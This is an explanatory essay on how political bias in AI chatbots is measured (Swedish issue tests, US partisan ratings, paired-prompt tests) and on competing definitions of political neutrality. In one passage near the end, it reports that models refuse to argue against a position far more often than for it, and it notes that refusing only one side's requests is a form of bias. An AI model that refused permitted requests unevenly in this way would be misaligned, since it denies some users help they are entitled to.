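Combining every template with neutral, positive and negative versions of every issue gave 107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 in total. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each response into one of five categories, from wholly supportive to wholly opposed, or marked it as a refusal.

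Grok's 77 answers to the neutral prompts about a third legal gender show how the score works. Eleven were wholly supportive, one was mostly supportive, 25 were neutral, 17 were mostly opposed and 20 were wholly opposed. The other three were refusals, which the researchers left out of the score:

score = (2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

An average near zero can come from balanced texts or from one-sided texts that cancel out. The researchers therefore also counted the issues on which at least half of a model's texts fell into a single category:

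| Model | Supportive | Neutral | Opposed | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 0 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 0 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 0 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 0 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 0 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 0 | 48 |

No model mostly opposed any of the proposals, even though they included both raising and lowering taxes, so this pattern can't be a political view. A likely cause is the wording of the neutral prompts. One example was a request for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a supportive answer. Because all the models received the same prompts, comparisons between them are more reliable than any single model's score.

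Grok stands out in those comparisons because its scores had an average correlation of only 0.63 with those of the other models, whose own averages were between 0.77 and 0.82. The largest difference was over whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, where Grok scored 1.22 and the others averaged −0.03. Grok was also more supportive of deporting people for minor offences, banning burqas in public and sending children to prison. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this with Elon Musk's stated wish to bring Grok closer to his own views (Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026).

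The evidence that the other models are in the political middle is weaker. Bruinsma and colleagues measured the average distance between each model's score and each party's position, out of a maximum of 4. The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52. However, after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

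Part of this result may come from the scale, which has no neutral position for parties. They can only score −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that wrote balanced text on every issue would therefore be 1.5 away from a party with strong positions on half of the issues, and 1.8 away from a party with strong positions on 80% of them. It would appear closest to whichever party had the fewest strong positions, even if that party was far from the centre.

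The user's instructions made much more difference than any model's default lean. When a prompt presented a proposal as a good idea, between 83% and 93% of the texts supported it, depending on the model. When it presented the proposal as a bad idea, at least 97% opposed it. These figures come from a model judge, and the researchers had not yet finished checking its ratings against those of human coders.

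### Asking people of both parties

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University measured slant by asking the public to judge it. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the partisan slant of the answers head to head, without naming the models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), which reports 180,126 evaluations, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

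Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from Musk's company xAI had the second strongest, despite its promise of unbiased answers. Participants' average ratings of models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

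Participants judged answers by what they left out as well as by the opinions they expressed. When asked about the death penalty, a model from Alibaba recommended abolition because it "promotes fairness", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Participants saw this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, participants found the answers less biased and trusted them more. Those answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, so participants may have been responding partly to a cautious tone.

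This method measures how people perceive an answer. Hall acknowledges that they may see a correct answer as biased, or a false one as neutral. After OpenAI responded to the study, the researchers told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that they had measured how users perceive the models' default answers, regardless of what the companies intended. Surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat for every new model.

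In June 2026 the *Washington Post* tested six newer models. It asked them political questions and counted the answers that presented arguments from only one side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports these results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
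| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini and Claude presented both sides in all their other answers. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Grok did so more often than any other model, including on transgender rights, but it gave only left-leaning arguments more often still. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built to have conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

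All of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 30. If the test had 30 questions, Claude and Grok differed by one purely left-leaning answer. The much larger gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance. But the count doesn't show how fairly an answer treats the two sides, since a long case for one and a single sentence for the other could still count as presenting both. The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer isn't always a fault.

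### The same request from opposite sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of how well a model serves users with opposing views. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political perspectives, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both answers were equally helpful. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

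Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four too small to matter. The Claude models, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic has found that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

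This method compares the answers to two opposing requests, so it is less useful for measuring which side a model takes when the user hasn't chosen one. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still recommend abolition whenever someone asks for its opinion. Anthropic's test includes some opinion questions, but the overall score averages them with essays, stories and jokes. Anthropic has published assessments of political bias for its models since February 2025, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again has a section on even-handedness.

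OpenAI also varies the political perspective of its prompts, but scores each answer separately. Its test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, one question is why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and another is why it doesn't use the military against an invasion. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking to score the answers from 0 to 1 on its five categories of bias.

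The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias. Charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. The overall score doesn't measure which side a model favours, so a model that always favoured the left could get the same score as one that favoured each side equally often.

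OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because that total includes answers about cooking, homework and code, the rate among political responses could be higher. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, the rate could be up to 1%. The test left out answers that rely on web search.

### Can one model judge another?

Both companies used their own models as judges. Anthropic checked its results with other judges and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human raters agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, but the two models may agree because they share a slant.

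The judges can also apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer only said the issue was complex instead of doing the task. Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

Models used as judges may also misplace the political centre. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A judge that mistakes neutral text for left-leaning would exaggerate another model's lean to the left. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, models are also poor at predicting whether people would see another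 model's answer as biased.

### Why the results differ

A model could write balanced text by default, argue either side equally well on request, and slightly prefer the left when it has to choose. It would look neutral in a writing test, even-handed in a paired test and far to the left on a forced questionnaire, and all three results would be correct. OpenAI's models partly fit this description. They wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 Swedish issues and scored 89% in Anthropic's test, but almost always chose the Democrat when Convovo made them name a candidate. GPT-5.5 gave one-sided answers to most of the *Washington Post*'s questions, which fits the description less well.

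The country may explain part of that difference, since a model could hold the same positions everywhere and be left of centre in one country but near the centre in another. GPT-5.5 supported a single-payer healthcare system and opposed the death penalty, which are both considered left-leaning positions in the United States. In Sweden, taxes already pay for most healthcare and the constitution bans the death penalty, so the same answers would be unremarkable. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in an earlier study with a similar design, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans on American issues.

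Models also change between tests. Americans rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning in 2025, while Grok was the most conservative of the six models in the Swedish test a year later. Americans also rated DeepSeek's models as nearly neutral, but 70% of the models' answers in the *Washington Post*'s test were purely left-leaning. The questions and the scoring differed as well, so we can't tell how much of either difference came from the models. To find out, researchers would have to apply several methods to the same model versions, using the same issues.

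Even the same version may behave differently in a product than in a test. OpenAI objected to Convovo's test because it used the developer interface, which OpenAI says does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Swedish researchers sent each prompt without any earlier conversation. Many chatbots now use a person's previous chats, and Bruinsma and colleagues plan to test whether this history changes the political content of the answers.

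## What could "politically neutral" mean for a model?

The tests of political lean disagree partly because each is based on a different idea of what a neutral model would do. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Under this definition, favouring could depend on the developer's intention, the content of an answer, its effect on readers, or how readers on each side judge it.

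The differences are easier to see with an example, such as whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a gradual rise to $15 would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and reduce employment by 1.4 million. People can accept both estimates and still disagree about the policy because they weigh poverty and jobs differently.

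### Aim, justification and effect

Philosophers developed several of these ideas for governments. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguishes neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A state has a neutral aim if it does nothing intended to promote one comprehensive doctrine over another. A comprehensive doctrine is a general view of what is right or good in life, such as a religion. A state has a neutral effect if its policies also make no doctrine more likely to win followers. Rawls defends neutrality of aim but thinks neutrality of effect is impossible in practice, because even a just constitution influences which ways of life survive.

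A rule has neutrality of justification if the state can defend it without claiming that one way of life is better than another. This is close to Rawls's idea of public reason, in which citizens defend basic political decisions with reasons that others could reasonably accept.

Joseph Raz describes a more demanding kind of neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his account, a person who is neutral in a conflict helps or hinders the sides equally, and acts that way because the effect is equal. Raz adds that neutrality can be a matter of degree. He doesn't think governments have to be neutral between good and bad ways of life.

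Suppose a developer trains a model to report official estimates about the minimum wage and never to recommend a policy. The developer doesn't want to help either side, so its aim is neutral. The developer can defend the rule to both sides, so the justification is neutral too. But if 100 people read one of the model's answers, and eight move towards supporting a higher minimum wage while three move against it, the effect is not neutral.

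In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) argues that developers shouldn't try to eliminate such effects. A model trained until conversations with it no longer changed how people planned to vote would have to hide or dispute any fact that might change someone's mind. It might leave out the job losses when talking to a supporter of the rise, and the fall in poverty when talking to an opponent.

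Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models moved voters up to two percentage points towards Joe Biden. He thinks the shift alone isn't evidence of bias, because it matters whether it came from good arguments or from omissions and manipulation.

### What changes when a company's model answers

A state has to decide whether to have a minimum wage and how high to set it. Whatever it decides, it can still be neutral in Rawls's sense, because a wage level is not a comprehensive doctrine, such as a religion. A model doesn't have to choose a policy, and a developer that promises neutrality between policies is promising more than Rawls required of governments.

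The First Amendment stops the US government from restricting speech because of the views it expresses, but it doesn't stop a company from selling a partisan model. Users can also switch to another model far more easily than citizens can move to another country. Fisher and colleagues say neutrality may not be desirable, partly because companies have free speech and many users prefer models that agree with them.

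Intention is a weaker test of neutrality for a model than for a law, because a model can pick up a slant from its training text that nobody wanted. A developer could aim for neutrality, never check for a slant, and sell a model whose answers all favoured the same side.

Neutrality could also be a property of the whole market instead of each model. Fisher and colleagues call this "neutrality through diversity". Some models might favour a higher minimum wage and others oppose it, and users would choose among them. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) prefer several models that people on all sides trust, because hostile groups with separate models might lose their shared source of information. They accept that there are also good arguments for models designed for advocacy.

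### Four working rules

Wikipedia's neutrality policy gives each view space in proportion to its weight in reliable sources. Suppose 15 of 20 reliable reviews of the research conclude that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate some jobs, and the other five find no measurable loss. An answer that followed the policy would give the first conclusion about three times as much space, even if the public were evenly split. The reviews can't settle whether higher pay for many workers justifies the loss of some jobs. On that question, the policy requires editors to attribute opinions to the people who hold them.

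Neutrality could mean treating mirrored requests equally, which is judged by comparing two answers. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic's aim of treating competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". If one user wants an essay for a $15 minimum wage and another wants one against it, the two essays should be equally good. But two equally misleading essays could also count as equal treatment.

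OpenAI has a related standard for slanted questions. The model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay neutral. A user who asks how a $15 minimum wage could possibly benefit anyone should get the same facts as one who asks why Congress is so cruel to low-paid workers.

A model can avoid openly favouring a side by refusing to answer, or by offering a related fact instead, such as that the federal minimum wage is $7.25. Fisher and colleagues warn that readers may take such a fact as an endorsement of the current figure. Refusal can also deprive people of information they need, for example about their legal rights, and it is a form of bias if the model refuses only requests from one side.

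The midpoint between two parties' positions is itself a policy, and perhaps one that neither party supports. If one party wants a $15 minimum wage and the other wants to keep it at $7.25, the midpoint is about $11.13. If the first party raised its demand to $20, the midpoint would rise to about $13.63, although nothing about wages or jobs had changed. A party could therefore move the "neutral" answer by making more extreme demands.

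### Maximum equal approval

Stray's own proposal, which he calls maximum equal approval, lets people on each side judge the answer. As many people as possible on each side should say that it fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve.

Suppose that researchers show four answers about the minimum wage to supporters and opponents of the rise:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap |
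|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| C | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| D | 80% | 72% | 8 points |

If the two sides are equally large, 70% of readers approve of A and 70% approve of B. Stray's definition favours A, because B gains approval among supporters of the rise by losing it among opponents. If 60% of the public supports the rise, 74% of readers approve of B and 70% approve of A. A developer that wanted to please as many users as possible would then choose B, but Stray's definition would still favour A, because it gives both sides equal weight, whatever their size.

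C is as balanced as A, but both sides like it less. Both sides prefer D to A, even though D is less balanced, and the original proposal is unclear about whether A or D should win. The formal version that Stray and colleagues published in 2026 first discards every answer that could be improved for one side without a loss for the other. The remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, are B and D, and D wins because it has the smaller gap.

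In principle, developers can reword an answer in so many small ways that some version on the frontier should have exactly equal approval from both sides. In practice, researchers test only a few answers, and which one is most balanced can depend on how they measure balance. If one answer has 75% approval from one side and 65% from the other, and a second has 62% and 66%, neither is better for both sides. The second has the smaller gap (4 points rather than 10), but the first has the higher minimum (65% rather than 62%).

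Stray calls his definition a quantitative version of Wikipedia's policy, but the two can conflict. Wikipedia follows its sources regardless of public opinion, while maximum equal approval depends on how the public reacts. In the example with 20 reviews, many supporters of the rise might object to an answer that gave three times as much weight to job losses.

### How 7,434 Americans rated the answers

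Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 American policy disputes, including the $15 minimum wage. For each dispute, they took ten questions, almost all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted. One minimum wage question was "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?"

Each question received eight answers of about 150 words. Five were default answers from models from different companies. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: an argument for each side and a balanced answer, which gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length and recommended neither. The researchers varied which side came first.

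The 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Scores run from 0 for strong disagreement with "I approve of this AI response" to 1 for strong agreement, with 0.75 for plain agreement. An average of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of people approved. Some of the averages across all 20 issues were:

| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
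|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal argument only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, each side rated it only 0.06 lower than an argument for its own position. Grok's default answers show why equal approval isn't enough. The two sides rated them almost equally, but both rated the balanced answer higher.

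The drop in ratings for balanced answers varied between issues. On abortion, conservatives rated the balanced answer 26 points lower than a conservative argument. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides". People with strong views often see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Some disapproval is therefore likely whatever the model writes.

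The results also depend on what researchers ask. Participants rated a balanced answer and an argument for their own side as almost equally fair, within two points of each other. People are evidently poor at noticing unfairness that benefits them, so researchers need ratings from both sides.

People can approve of an answer that also changes their minds. One participant who liked Gemini's answer on the minimum wage wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before", and added that a rise could also hurt people. The answer met Stray's standard for this reader, but its influence on the reader's view would count against the model under neutrality of effect.

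The study is a limited guide to real use. The participants all lived in the United States and were younger and more often female than the population. They judged short answers to other people's questions, so their approval may not predict which model they would choose for themselves.

### Approval, truth and power

People can approve of an answer that is false. Stray and colleagues limited their study to disputes about values, but they expect the method to encourage accuracy because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. If an answer left out the estimated job losses, for example, opponents of the rise would probably notice. But neither side would have a reason to object to a falsehood that both believe. The researchers leave the method's effect on accuracy to future studies.

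Another objection is that treating unequal groups equally preserves the advantage of the stronger one. Employers may have more political influence than low-paid workers, for example. Stray and colleagues reply that the less powerful group is often the smaller one, so equal weighting helps it. They add that people often disagree about who holds the power, and that favouring one side would drive the other away. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be better.

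Someone also has to decide which sides count. People may want to abolish the minimum wage, keep it, raise it to $15 or raise it further. Stray and colleagues suggest using the distribution of public opinion to decide. If an answer has room for four positions, any group that shares a view and makes up at least a quarter of the population should find that view represented. If only a tenth of people wanted to abolish the minimum wage, their view might be left out, however good their arguments were.

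### The US government's definition

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that gives the United States an official definition of neutrality for models that federal agencies buy. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order tells the government to be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

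The order contains two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them.

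The ban on encoded judgements mostly concerns the developer's intent. If a model's default answers all support a $15 minimum wage because its training text did, the developer has not intentionally encoded that judgement. The ban's exception also appears to let a developer build in a political judgement if it tells users.

It is debatable whether the order has a neutral justification. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies in AI, and names no conservative counterpart in that passage. But its stated objection is that this ideology suppresses or distorts facts, and people of any party could oppose doing that.

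The Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December 2025. Agencies had to put both principles into new contracts for language models, and had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Sellers must provide basic documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. For some uses, agencies can also request system prompts, the results of bias tests, and details of any changes made to comply with another government's rules. The guidance sets no minimum score for models and exempts national security systems. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

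Individual agencies then wrote their own contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing officials dated 8 May, contains a broader definition than the order's. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, a model's answers must not consistently help or harm any party, ideology or viewpoint, even unintentionally. Contractors must test for bias, including with pairs of prompts, and correct any serious bias at their own expense. The department can withhold payment if they don't. The clause doesn't yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, which cover most of its national laboratories.

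### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models, forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or by refusing to discuss controversial subjects (OpenAI, 2025). On moral questions, the model should generally give relevant context without taking a stance. It should present the strongest arguments for each significant position and allocate attention to these positions "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

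Public acceptance and evidence can conflict. If most voters supported the $15 minimum wage but most studies found job losses, the rule wouldn't clearly determine how much space each side should get. OpenAI's sample answer on a similar question, whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, has one paragraph for each side and recommends neither.

The Model Spec also limits neutrality. It says the model should plainly condemn slavery and genocide, and shouldn't invent a debate where no valid opposing view exists. OpenAI doesn't define exactly which cases these are.

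Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy, which is close to Stray's view that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of all sides. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises neutrality in every product. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats balanced perspectives on controversial topics as a default that businesses using Claude can turn off, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. OpenAI also lets businesses build assistants that argue one side, and acknowledges that users may not know the assistant was instructed to do so. A federal contractor that did this without telling users could violate the order, which makes an exception only for judgements that users request or can readily see.

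OpenAI has stricter rules for its own ChatGPT service. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to never using system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Like the federal order, this commitment depends on intention. In January 2025, OpenAI removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy proposal for the US government. A spokesperson said the change was meant to streamline the document, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025).

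### Answers that pass one definition and fail another

The table applies some of these definitions to five possible answers about the $15 minimum wage. It assumes that reliable sources put more weight on job losses than on the benefits, and that many supporters of the rise distrust those sources.

| Answer | Satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each side, no recommendation | Probably maximum equal approval | Wikipedia's policy, because the sources are not evenly split |
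| Space in proportion to reliable sources | Wikipedia's policy | Maximum equal approval, because many supporters object |
| "I can't discuss political questions" | Silence as neutrality | OpenAI's rule against avoiding controversial subjects |
| "Raise it to about $11" | The midpoint between the parties | OpenAI's rule against taking a stance |
| Only arguments for the rise, a habit learned from the corpus | Neutrality of aim | The Department of Energy's clause, if the model does this systematically |

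Better writing can't always resolve the conflict between the first two answers. When one side rejects the sources that the other side trusts, a developer has to decide whether the sources or the readers determine how much space each view gets.

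## Can any model be politically unbiased?

Choosing a definition may not be enough, because some writers argue that no model could be completely neutral. Fisher and colleagues hold that true political neutrality is neither fully attainable nor always desirable. They take several of their arguments from an older debate about whether a state can be neutral. In outline, the arguments are:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
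|---|---|---|
| The centre is a position | A neutral answer favours no position. Every recommendation, including a moderate one, is somebody's position. | No recommendation is neutral. |
| Silence helps the stronger side | If nobody intervenes in an unequal contest, the stronger side wins. Anyone who could have changed the result and didn't has helped the winner. | Refusing to answer is not neutral. |
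| Neutrality is itself a value | A developer needs a reason to make a model neutral. Every such reason rests on a value, such as tolerance, that some people reject. | A neutral model favours people who share that value. |
| Nobody can check | Neutrality concerns either effects or aims. Nobody can foresee all the effects or see the aims. | Nobody can establish that a model is neutral. |
| Every corpus is a selection | A model learns from a corpus. Every corpus leaves out most text, and no rule for choosing the rest is neutral. | Every model starts with a slant. |

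### The centre

*The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) gives a numerical version of the argument about the centre. Suppose one citizen wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6. The state can be neutral between them by supplying 1, which is 5 units from each. If a third citizen wants 1, that supply gives them exactly what they want, and no amount is equally far from all three.

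Iwasa adds that the state could approach neutrality by supplying an absurd amount, such as 1,000. The distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are almost equal in proportion, but nobody would want the result. The absolute gap between the best-served and worst-served citizens would grow from 5 units to 10.

The state in this example has to supply some amount, but a model doesn't have to recommend a minimum wage. It can describe the main proposals and leave the choice to the user. The argument therefore shows that recommending the midpoint doesn't make a model neutral, but it gives little reason to doubt the neutrality of a model that recommends nothing.

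A model that scores near zero on a political questionnaire is not necessarily neutral. Stray and colleagues point out that nobody has argued that the zero point of such a questionnaire is neutral. In their survey of Americans, views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal–conservative axis, so a model at the centre of that axis could be far from the centre on either issue.

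### Silence

The argument about silence goes back to an example by the philosopher Alan Montefiore, which Iwasa retells. Two quarrelling children each ask their father to take their side. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or gives both children the same help.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that inaction favours the stronger side, but Joseph Raz thinks the father in the example is neutral but unfair to the weaker child, so neutrality and fairness can conflict. If Raz is right, the second premise is wrong, and the example is a reason not to want neutrality in every dispute.

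Raz illustrates the problem with silence using a war between Ethiopia and Somalia in which Uruguay traded with neither side. Suppose Uruguay could have sold a useful commodity that only one side lacked. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to start selling to stay neutral. But most people would say that starting to supply one side in the middle of a war would break its neutrality.

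Wojciech Sadurski replies that the answer depends on what the two sides could reasonably expect. Neither side had counted on Uruguay, so it hindered neither of them. Iwasa objects that reasonable expectations can differ even in the same circumstances.

The reply works fairly well for models, at least in clear cases. If a chatbot has always explained local ballot measures and stops a week before the vote, users lose help they were counting on, and the campaign with more money for advertising may benefit. Users lose nothing if the chatbot never discussed ballot measures. The argument is strongest against neutrality of effect, since a developer whose chatbot refuses all such questions may still have a neutral aim.

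Models refuse some kinds of requests more often than others. In a study of passages in 16 languages, Amayuelas and colleagues confirmed 2.86 times as many refusals to argue against a position as refusals to argue for it. Even someone who considers refusal neutral would object to this imbalance.

### The values behind neutrality

People disagree about neutrality as well as policies. Law and Religion Forum (2012) reports the criticism that a government stops being neutral when it endorses neutrality, because some religions reject neutral government. Iwasa, following the legal scholar Michael Perry, argues that neutral politics has no neutral justification. Someone who wants a theocracy, for example, will not accept tolerance as a reason for neutral politics.

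In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten accepts this but denies that it matters. He treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, one that follows from other values that need not be neutral. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. Its motive is partial, but it can still treat Denmark and Norway alike.

*Neutrality, Political* argues that a principle based on equality or autonomy can't require neutrality about all values. Patten bases neutrality on giving people a fair opportunity to live by their own ideas of a good life, so he thinks the state need not be neutral toward views that would deny others that opportunity. He also thinks more important considerations can override the duty to be neutral.

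A developer could reason in the same way. It might want its model to be neutral about tax rates because it respects users' right to make up their own minds, and that same reason would count against neutrality about whether women should vote. The argument from values rules out neutrality about everything, but not neutrality within limits that the developer can state and defend. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede, in discussing alternative views, that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance.

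### Aims, effects and treatment

The argument that nobody can check whether a model is neutral doesn't show that neutrality is impossible, since a model could be neutral without anyone being able to prove it. There is also less uncertainty about models than about governments, because researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times and measure how the answers affect randomly assigned readers. Internal documents and system prompts can reveal a developer's aims, as Grok's instructions did.

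Patten also rejects the premise that neutrality must concern either aims or effects, because he finds both definitions unsatisfactory. A state that established one church purely to strengthen public order would have a neutral aim, yet most people would not call the policy neutral. Almost no policy has neutral effects, since even freedom of speech makes unpopular ways of life harder to sustain.

His alternative is neutrality of treatment, which depends on the policy itself. If a state taxes the goods needed for one way of life at 15% and the goods needed for another at 25%, it treats the two ways of life unequally, whatever it intended and whether or not anyone changes their habits. A town that opens a field to every sport treats softball and cricket equally, even if too few people want to play cricket to form a team.

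Tests that compare a model's answers to mirrored requests, such as Anthropic's, measure something close to neutrality as Patten defines it. Evaluators can run them without knowing the developer's motives or what readers later believe. But Patten's definition requires a measure of treatment that doesn't depend on its effects. Counting words would meet that requirement, though it misses most of what matters. Judging whether two essays are equally persuasive would not, because persuasiveness is an effect on readers.

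### Neutral compared with what?

No selection of text is neutral in itself, but that doesn't mean every finished model is slanted, because later training and instructions also change the answers. In Stray and colleagues' study, liberals and conservatives approved of GPT-5.4's balanced answers almost equally, although models like it learn from web text that nobody has balanced.

Fisher and colleagues add that a model generates its words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a one-sided answer. This rules out perfect neutrality in every answer. A model could still meet a definition of neutrality based on averages, but a user who asks only once sees only one answer.

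The lack of a baseline is a more serious problem, because it also threatens claims that one model is more neutral than another, which need a point to measure from. According to Iwasa, Raz argues that there are always several baselines, that they lead to conflicting judgements, and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one.

Fisher and colleagues nevertheless take their main reply from Raz, who also wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree." This seems to conflict with Iwasa's account, in which Raz denies that a state can even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good life. The two claims are compatible if the first is about a particular dispute with an agreed baseline. With such a baseline, someone who sends one army 10 trucks and the other 12 is closer to neutral than someone who sends 10 and 50. Raz's denial is about disputes over how people should live, where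 the baseline is part of the disagreement. Fisher and colleagues' reply therefore works only where people can agree on a baseline.

People can agree that one corpus is less neutral than another without agreeing on what share of its documents should support each side. Suppose that three corpora each contain 1,000 documents about a protest, and that 500, 900 and 1,000 of them support the government. Someone who thinks the right share is 50% will prefer the first corpus, and someone who thinks it is 90% will prefer the second. But both will rank the third below the second, as will anyone else who thinks the right share is below 95%. So we can say that deleting the last criticism from a corpus makes it less neutral.

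### What should a balanced corpus balance?

Whether a document is left-leaning depends on the country, so a developer who trains on equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents may balance them for one country but not for another. Suppose the parties in country A argue about whether the state or private insurers should pay for healthcare, while every major party in country B agrees that the state should pay and they argue about who should run the clinics. A document supporting state payment would then be left-leaning in country A but not in country B.

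| Position in the document | Documents | Side in country A | Side in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance without subsidies | 20 | Right | Right |
| Private insurance with subsidies | 30 | Right | Right |
| The state pays and private clinics compete | 35 | Left | Right |
| The state pays and runs every clinic | 15 | Left | Left |

The corpus has 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning documents by country A's standards, but 15 left-leaning and 85 right-leaning ones by country B's. The developer could balance it for country B by adding 70 documents that are left-leaning by both countries' standards. The corpus would then have 120 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning documents by country A's standards.

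Measurement error is another difficulty. In a test on American news, Ceron and colleagues' classifier identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. If a developer adjusted a collection of similar articles until the classifier counted equal numbers from each side, and it made no other mistakes, the collection would contain about 1.27 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one (0.75 / 0.59).

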